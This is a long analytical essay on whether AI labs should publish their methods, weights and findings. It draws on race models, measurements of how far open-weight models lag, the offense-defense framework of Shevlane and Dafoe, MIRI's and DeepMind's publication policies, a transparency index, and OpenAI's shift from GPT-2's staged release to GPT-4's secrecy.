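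A lab that publishes its test scores shows rivals how far it has got, which moves the race towards the right-hand column. Publishing its methods probably narrows the range of capabilities and lets more teams compete, roughly as in the bottom two rows. Both changes raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would reduce enmity and therefore the risk. They didn't work out which effect is larger.

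The danger of information in the model comes from a few strong assumptions. Only one team can win, and the race then ends. Each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so customers never reward a lab for a more reliable product. Teams can see one another's capabilities but can't make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. If they could do that, knowing more about one another might well make them safer. Even under these assumptions, public information does no harm when the leader is far enough ahead. With a lead of 1 or more, Heron's lab would choose complete safety.

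In 2013 the researchers thought the left-hand column came close to describing real teams, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today companies publish test scores with each new model and outsiders rank the models within days, so the right-hand column is more realistic. But the assumption of a single winner has not held so far, since several companies sell models of similar quality and no release has ended the competition.

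There is some evidence that the race has sped up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading closed labs released a new model every 213 days on average between 2022 and 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days since 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, it released the related model Fable about 114 days later. Labs did not spend all of this time on safety, so the shorter gap is only weak evidence that they are spending less time on it.

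OpenAI and Anthropic are both closed labs, so secrecy hasn't prevented a race between them. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 suggests that a lab in a close race can slow down a little, though six weeks is much less than the six months in Bostrom's example.

### How far behind open models are

Both arguments hold only if publishing keeps weaker labs close to the leaders. The usual check is to measure the open-closed lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

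Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the simplest method to measure the lag. He took an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

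The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. That standard is generous, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

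Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from different data. It used the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete in about half of attempts, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so gaining that lead would have taken them about 4.4 months.

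These numbers probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, with a minimum of four, although by Raschka's method it was only 95 days behind at release. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, while the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

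It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average was three months for 2023 to October 2025, so by that measure the gap has grown slightly. Mozilla found that open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed models in about 11 months if both trends continued. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first major closed model of each period. The lag was 8.5 months for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

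Closed labs have also been releasing models faster. At the average release rate for each period, the earlier lag of 8.5 months covered about two closed releases, and the later lag of 4.8 months covered nearly three. Open models are catching up in calendar time but, by this count, not in model generations. Mowshowitz made a similar point: "the months are denser now".

### What published methods are worth

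Spending on computing explains much of the remaining gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lab with less to spend can invent better methods, copy other people's, or train its model on a stronger model's answers, which people loosely call distillation.

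Epoch AI doubted that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A lab still has to work out which methods matter, run experiments and train a new model, and its richer rivals can copy its methods in return. Distillation looked more useful, perhaps cutting the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not enough to close the gap. Distillation also doesn't depend on labs publishing anything, as xAI's use of OpenAI's models showed.

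Even a university group with a good idea may find that others gain more from it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert traces the history of Gated Delta Networks, a method for handling long texts more efficiently that appeared in late 2024. Academics did much of the work on this family of methods. By mid-2026, Moonshot was using a related method in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The academics could not have trained a model of that size themselves. Moonshot credits the related method and other improvements with making its training about 2.5 times as efficient.

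This is the case Bostrom describes in which computing is scarce. Publishing methods mostly helps the companies and governments that can afford to use them, though it can still prevent one of them from gaining a monopoly. A hospital or a small business gains far more from published model weights, because somebody else has already paid for the training. According to Epoch AI, it takes a year or less for models that run on a consumer graphics card to match what the best models could do.

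### How much time closing buys

A lab that keeps its weights secret delays open models of the same strength by about four to six months. Epoch AI pointed out that even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Secrecy about methods therefore explains at most the remaining one to three months, and a shortage of computing power probably accounts for some of that.

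Rivals usually start catching up when a closed lab releases its model, because they can then study its behaviour and collect its answers. A lab can therefore gain time by delaying the release. The 218 days between GPT-4's training and its release were longer than rivals' entire lag behind closed labs today.

If making an AI safe takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, closed weights alone might give a lab just enough time to do it before open models catch up. They give it much less time against other closed labs, which are rarely more than a few months behind. Lambert thinks closed models' current lead of several months is a useful buffer, but warns that even nine months gives society very little time to prepare.

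### Ball and Barak

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, two people at OpenAI disagreed publicly about how open weights affect power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, and argued that they discourage companies from investing in the most advanced models. He also argued that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that he called this future "a dystopian hellscape". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued that open weights decentralise AI.

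Ball's claim about investment is the problem Bostrom raised about monopoly profits, applied to model weights. Lambert, who supports open models, accepts that if customers can use a nearly equal model for less, closed labs earn smaller profits to spend on their next model, and investors value the labs less. But he thinks this is good for society because it spreads AI through the economy, keeps power from concentrating in a few labs, and gives people longer to deal with new dangers.

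If Ball and Lambert are right, open weights make the race closer but also slower. The usual race argument accounts for only the first effect. Someone who worries mainly about safety might welcome open weights because they slow the race, which is why Ball dislikes them, as long as the slower race gave the leaders enough time to make up for their smaller lead.

So far the effect on investment looks small. Mowshowitz reported that Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day investors reacted to Kimi K3, and Nvidia's fell more than 2%. But Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, by Cloutier and colleagues' estimate, while open models were catching up fastest. Many customers evidently still pay extra for the best model. Mowshowitz wrote that he would pay ten times as much for it for much of his own use.

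Ball's prediction about the state is more speculative. He presumably reasons that if no company can earn back the cost of training a model, only governments will pay for it. Truth on the Market rejected both of his claims, arguing that they rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Bostrom had described how a company can profit from software it gives away by selling support for it. Moonshot, a private company, also sells access to Kimi K3, and demand was so high that it ran out of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Governments are involved in open AI as well. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country to open-source AI that same week, and a public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers. But the Swiss model competes with private ones and hasn't replaced them.

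The evidence on decentralisation is mixed too. Open weights have spread the power to run AI much more widely than the power to build it. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of the eight. Any company with enough computers can run these models, so no single company controls access to them. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through it.

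A leading company can also use an open release to protect its position. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, which was then two years old, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. Willison (2026) reproduced the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Ball described the same effect on investment, but here the companies losing funding would have been OpenAI's potential rivals.

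## When a research finding should be published

Besides helping rival labs catch up, publishing a finding may help some people do harm and others prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out how to weigh these two effects. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of labs, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

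Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a 2019 dispute over whether to release models that generate text. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released the code. The team reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed something to study. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for holding back a similar model, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and should be shared for that reason. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and they doubted that those arguments suited AI.

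### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know anyway. If attackers would have found the result themselves or got it from one another, publishing it helps them little. Researchers often add that another lab will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every lab can use it, and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful for designing a rule for everyone, but less helpful to a lab acting alone. If its rivals will publish next month regardless, withholding the result delays its release by only a month.

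Attackers also need to be able to use the result, and they may lack the skill, money or equipment. So publication most helps people who could apply a discovery but couldn't have made it, a range of ability that the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the lab publishes. An original idea mainly helps skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from a published description of the method. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

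The same two questions apply to defenders, but a defence must also be possible, somebody has to develop it, and the people at risk have to adopt it.

All of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a flaw therefore tends to improve security, provided the software's maker gets a warning first.

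In other fields, publishing a finding does less to help people protect themselves. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and they had a point, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. The problem is worse in nuclear engineering, where the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

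Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. No update can remove this habit, and few people would want one. Software might detect the fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

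Defenders in AI may also learn less from a publication than defenders in other fields. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and would probably have discovered a useful result on its own, while most people who want to abuse its site would not.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing does in computer security. They supported this with examples rather than measurements, and most of the examples involve deceiving people. The case for publishing is stronger when the misuse is ordinary hacking, as some AI misuse is, because defenders can still patch the flaw.

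They also advised researchers to judge a whole line of research, not just the current paper. Some people had thought OpenAI's text generator harmless because users couldn't easily steer what it wrote. Within months, Grover and a model from Salesforce let users steer the text with details such as an article's title.

### Two findings from Heron's lab

Suppose Heron's lab develops a training method that halves the cost of building a model like Heron. Suppose it also develops a test of several hundred questions that measures how much a model could help someone create a dangerous virus.

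| | Cheaper training method | Test for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Rich rivals might find it within months, but small groups wouldn't | Probably not, but they can try models out for themselves |
| Could attackers use it? | Only if they can still afford to train a large model | Somewhat, to choose the most helpful model or to train one to score higher |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Other leading labs might | Leading labs may have their own tests, but smaller developers may not |
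| Could defenders act on it? | Barely, though universities could afford larger experiments | Yes, by testing models and adding safeguards before release |

The training method looks fairly harmless if the only worry is deliberate misuse. If it cuts the cost of a model from $200 million to $100 million, a criminal gang still can't afford one. But Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that researchers could apply the same questions to people who are careless rather than malicious. The worry is then the developer Alexander described, who has plenty of money and little patience for safety tests. That developer is squarely in the Goldilocks zone, and publishing the method does almost nothing to protect anyone else. So the main reasons to keep it secret are the risk of accidents and the race between labs.

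The test is a better candidate for publication, but perhaps not all of it. An attacker might learn something from some of the questions. If the questions appear online, later models may also be trained on them and could then answer from memory, which would make the test useless. Heron's lab could publish its method and Heron's score, and give the questions only to other developers and government testers. The test would do the most good for closed models, because the few companies that control them can add safeguards to every copy at once. Developers can't do that for weights that people have already downloaded, so a bad score would only be a warning.

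### Where safety and capability research overlap

Labs can't simply publish their safety research and withhold whatever makes AI more capable, because some research falls into both categories. The virus test is a safety tool, but it also gives an attacker a score to train towards, and rivals can learn something about how capable Heron is from its published result. Similarly, a method for making Heron do what its users intend reduces the risk of accidents and also makes Heron a better product. The same is true of the experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude agents look for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, because a lab that can supervise a strong model well can also get more useful work out of it.

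The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the theory of how to align AI, faced this problem with its own research. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* uses examples from mathematics to describe two ways its work might turn out.

The harmless example is interval arithmetic. An ordinary program might store the square root of 2 as 1.414, which is slightly too low. With interval arithmetic, it stores lower and upper limits, such as 1.414 and 1.415, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If a theory of safe AI was like this, MIRI wanted to spread it as widely as possible.

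The other example is probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's theory was like this, it might help people build more powerful AI in ways nobody could predict, perhaps five or ten years later. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find.

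Bostrom allowed for this problem by judging different types of openness separately. He thought openness about safety methods "seems unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He wanted outside critics, and he also argued that safety benefits everyone, so a company can't capture all the value of working on it. Independent researchers, who are less interested in profit, may therefore spend more of their effort on safety than the company's own staff would. He noted that this argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic lab, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its focus.

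Bostrom welcomed openness about goals partly because it should attract support to the projects whose goals most people like. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge. It would help society prepare and let governments see when they needed to step in, but it might also make the race worse, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Bostrom's distinctions work well for something like a lab's plans, which contain little technical information, but less well for a research result that belongs in two of his categories at once.

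### MIRI's default of secrecy

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless somebody explicitly chose to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Altman had proposed the opposite rule for OpenAI, with release as the default.

Fear of speeding up AI was one of several reasons MIRI kept research private. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from promising ideas when they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private, because they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

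MIRI also thought that its unfinished work would be of little use to anyone. It compared this work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. This would be a reason to save time by not writing papers even if the research posed no danger.

The institute expected the policy to make it much harder to attract researchers and donors, get criticism from outsiders and help people elsewhere who were working on the same problems. It also recognised that the longer it waited to publish, the more likely others were to waste effort rediscovering its results.

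By 2024 MIRI was moving towards policy and public outreach, which it had said in 2018 was not its strength. A reader responding to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time. Outsiders can't easily judge whether secrecy helped or hurt the research, because they haven't seen the results.

### Google DeepMind's tighter review

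Google DeepMind's review rules, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025, seem to have more to do with competition. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The rules delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini model look worse than others.

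One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing the 2017 "transformer" paper, in which Google researchers described the design behind today's language models. A company would understandably regret publishing that paper, because OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, and investors worried that Google had lost its lead.

According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, DeepMind defended the rules by saying that the review tells researchers early on what they will be able to publish, so they don't waste effort, and that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This may well be true, but the number of papers doesn't show whether they include the most important ones.

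In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would share something like AlphaFold so readily under its new rules. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold 2. She may be too pessimistic, since the reported delay applies to papers on generative AI and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

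Withholding papers about models' weaknesses is more worrying. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A weakness in a model is much like a software flaw, which researchers usually report privately to the maker before publishing. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, these papers are among the most likely to help defenders. MIRI's rule might well have allowed their release for the safety benefit.

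Staff at DeepMind may also find it hard to describe such problems in public. The contract terms that Wilkins reported on in November 2026 restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Until it does, people who signed them have to trust Google not to apply the restriction.

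### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether a lab's claims are true. Suppose Heron's lab announces that Heron refuses 99% of dangerous requests. To check this, an outsider would need the requests, any instructions Heron received with them, and the code used to classify responses as refusals. Small differences in these details can greatly change the result. The outsider would also need to know whether the lab had trained Heron on the same requests. If it had, the figure would be poor evidence of how Heron responds to new ones.

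*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies usually publish some tests of their models' abilities and risks. But they often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before its release. None of the 13 companies studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

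A lab can reduce this problem by giving the details privately to auditors or a government. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly take this approach. It keeps hazardous details from attackers and is probably the best arrangement for something like the virus questions, but it is a poor substitute for publication for most other information.

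### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues, from Stanford and other universities, have tried to measure how much companies disclose. Their index gives each company a score out of 100, based on 100 questions about the company and its main model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

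The researchers contacted 23 companies for the third edition, published in December 2025, and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
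| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The three leading companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers before they buy.

Companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The fall in 2025 exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the questions and made several harder. They also added four companies that averaged about 22. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but it stopped doing so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

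The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

Scores vary widely among companies that release their weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

A lab earns points on the index for publishing its training code as well as for describing its risk tests, so a high score isn't always good for safety by Bostrom's standards. However, a lab worried about helping reckless rivals could leave all 34 questions about how it built its model unanswered. If it also kept secret the weights and basic facts such as the model's size and design, which OpenAI had already left out of its report on GPT-4, it would lose only five more points and could still score 61.

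The leading AI companies score far below that, so the danger of sharing their methods can't explain most of what they withhold. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

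## How OpenAI explained each step away from open release

Between 2018 and 2023 OpenAI became less open in four steps and published its reasons each time. It warned that it would publish less, held back the weights of the largest GPT-2 model for nine months, sold access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights, and did not disclose how it built GPT-4. Critics have accused the company of using safety as an excuse for commercial decisions.

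### The Charter's warning

In the *OpenAI charter*, a short statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to provide "public goods", which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. But it expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

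OpenAI withheld nothing at this point, and it offered no evidence for its forecast. It didn't say what kind of research would become too dangerous to publish, or how anyone would recognise it. Still, OpenAI had now said publicly that it would become less open, which Sutskever had told only his co-founders in 2016.

OpenAI's leaders also had good reason by then to expect commercial pressure. They had calculated in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. According to OpenAI, they and Musk decided late that year to create a for-profit company, though they couldn't agree on its terms. The Charter mentions a need for "substantial resources", but not in the passage on publishing. A company that raises billions usually has to sell something, and it is harder to sell what people can download for free. OpenAI could have warned the public that commercial pressure might also lead it to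 publish less, but it gave only safety and security as reasons.

### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the warning on 14 February 2019, when it published *Better language models and their implications*. The post introduced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made mistakes about how the world works, such as describing fires burning under water.

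OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

OpenAI offered little evidence in February. It showed samples of GPT-2's writing and pointed out that political groups were already using fake accounts to harass people, but it had not tested whether GPT-2 would help these groups. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment", said it wasn't sure it was the right one, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

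Some people suspected OpenAI of other motives, such as wanting media attention. That charge appears in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published the next day. The author felt that few people had made a thoughtful case for releasing the model, so the essay focuses on that case, without claiming to settle the question.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, and by November it had published the full model.

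| Month in 2019 | Version released | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. When it released the full model, it wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". The February post contains no such plan, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a change of position. OpenAI seems to have worked out its policy as it went along, which is reasonable for an experiment, but its later description makes the process sound tidier than it was.

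### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

Staged release gave outside researchers time to test some of the fears. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written. In one group, 72% found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had first picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects GPT-2's performance with human help. In its August post releasing a model twice the size of the previous one, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

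The Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version released in May scored 6.07, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. This reasoning is sound for the last stage, but it also implies that the August release was the riskier decision, because the score rose more than three times as much between the May and August versions.

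OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got each version to produce propaganda for its ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Its usefulness was limited because people write most of what appears online, so even a low error rate could flag many human posts. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector mistakes 5% of the human posts for GPT-2's. It would catch 9,500 GPT-2 posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought a detector used on its own would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

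By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his full-sized version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but he then decided to withhold it.

Two master's students at Brown University did release their copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models and trained theirs on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. The students adapted the code for Grover, the fake-news generator, and collected their own version of OpenAI's dataset. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that it plainly wasn't. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written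 text.

OpenAI kept the dataset secret, which unintentionally led the students to publish their substitute. By April 2023, people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI had claimed only that withholding GPT-2 would gain time, and it did. In August nobody had yet publicly released a model of the same size, so the delay was at least six months. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover also adopted staged releases. It is harder to say whether the extra time was useful. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the model's remaining code and weights. The precautions may have worked, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. The staged release couldn't show which was true, because nobody knows what would have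 happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

Other developers have found it difficult to hold a model back while they study it. According to Solaiman, Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a public paper in May 2020 but, as TechTalks pointed out, did not make the model available to download. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June OpenAI launched an API that let approved customers use the model.

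OpenAI (2020) explained why it had not open-sourced the model, giving first a commercial reason, then a practical one and then a safety one.

The commercial reason was that selling access would help pay for OpenAI's research, safety and policy work. This is easy to believe, because OpenAI had spent the previous year raising money, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in July 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the two largest versions of GPT-2. The headline of Kahn's Fortune article, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019), ends with "Got Into Bed With Microsoft".

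The practical reason was that GPT-3 was too expensive for most people to run. Its weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than any one graphics card of the time could hold. OpenAI argued that only large companies would benefit from downloading the model, while small businesses could afford an API. That supports offering an API, but it is a weak reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have done both. Other companies with large computers could then have run GPT-3 for small businesses too, probably at a lower price. They would also have competed with OpenAI, so the practical reason depends partly on the commercial one.

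The safety reason was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the API for harassment, spam or deception, but could not take back weights that people had downloaded. OpenAI also thought it was "inherently safer" to start with a few users and add more over time. Customers had to pass a review before launching a product, and OpenAI was warier of products that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject.

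OpenAI supported this with an argument, not with evidence that anyone had misused a model. Seven months earlier, it had found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. But GPT-3 was much more capable, and OpenAI was right that nobody could recall it if the first evidence of misuse came after release. OpenAI had assumed it would release the full GPT-2 model unless it found a problem, but it announced no conditions for releasing GPT-3's weights.

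Restricting access to GPT-3 limited research on it. Academics could apply for access to study its risks, and tens of thousands did, but OpenAI started with "a very limited number" of them. Anyone with a suitable computer could study whichever version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released, without its permission.

### Microsoft's exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 to build the technology into its products and services. Customers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, but according to GeekWire, only Microsoft would get the code and the advances behind it. OpenAI (2020) announced the same day that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft, but did not use the word "exclusive".

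Safety, one of the reasons OpenAI had given in June, doesn't readily explain why Microsoft's GPT-3 licence had to be exclusive. Sharing the model with Microsoft was consistent with that reason, since Microsoft could also screen its customers, but Google or Amazon could have screened theirs just as well. OpenAI might reply, correctly, that every additional company with the weights makes a leak more likely, but exclusivity was also worth a lot to Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

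Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyer confronted him with the post at the 2026 trial, to show that he had waited too long to sue. Musk replied that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and free to release its technology to the public. He also acknowledged that his own company, xAI, had not open-sourced its latest models.

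OpenAI later produced evidence for its safety argument. In March 2024, it sent comments to a US government agency that was considering policy on open weights (OpenAI, 2024). It said that it and Microsoft had caught several governments' hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI would not have seen the hackers if they had been using downloaded weights. This is an advantage of an API, although OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers. In the same comments, OpenAI repeated the commercial and safety reasons for its 2020 decision but left out the practical one.

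### GPT-4

OpenAI had disclosed the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and roughly how it had trained them. It stopped doing this with GPT-4, which it announced on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual design for language models, that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, and that human ratings helped to shape its answers. All of this was standard practice, so competitors learned very little from it. The report "contains no further details" about the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method.

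With GPT-3, OpenAI had withheld the weights but published a good account of its work. Now it was also withholding findings, which its launch post had encouraged staff to publish.

OpenAI gave two reasons in half a sentence, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models, without saying which reason applied to which withheld detail. It attached a long discussion of GPT-4's risks, including disinformation and hacking, but that is evidence about the danger of using GPT-4, not of knowing how many weights it has. OpenAI also said it planned to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

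OpenAI released some things that help with safety, as the Charter had said it would. It published the discussion of risks and gave away Evals, its software for testing models. It also described how it had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI presented this as important for safety because developers could know in advance what a model would be able to do. But the result also encourages competitors deciding whether to spend heavily on a larger model, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI was withholding whatever would most speed up a race.

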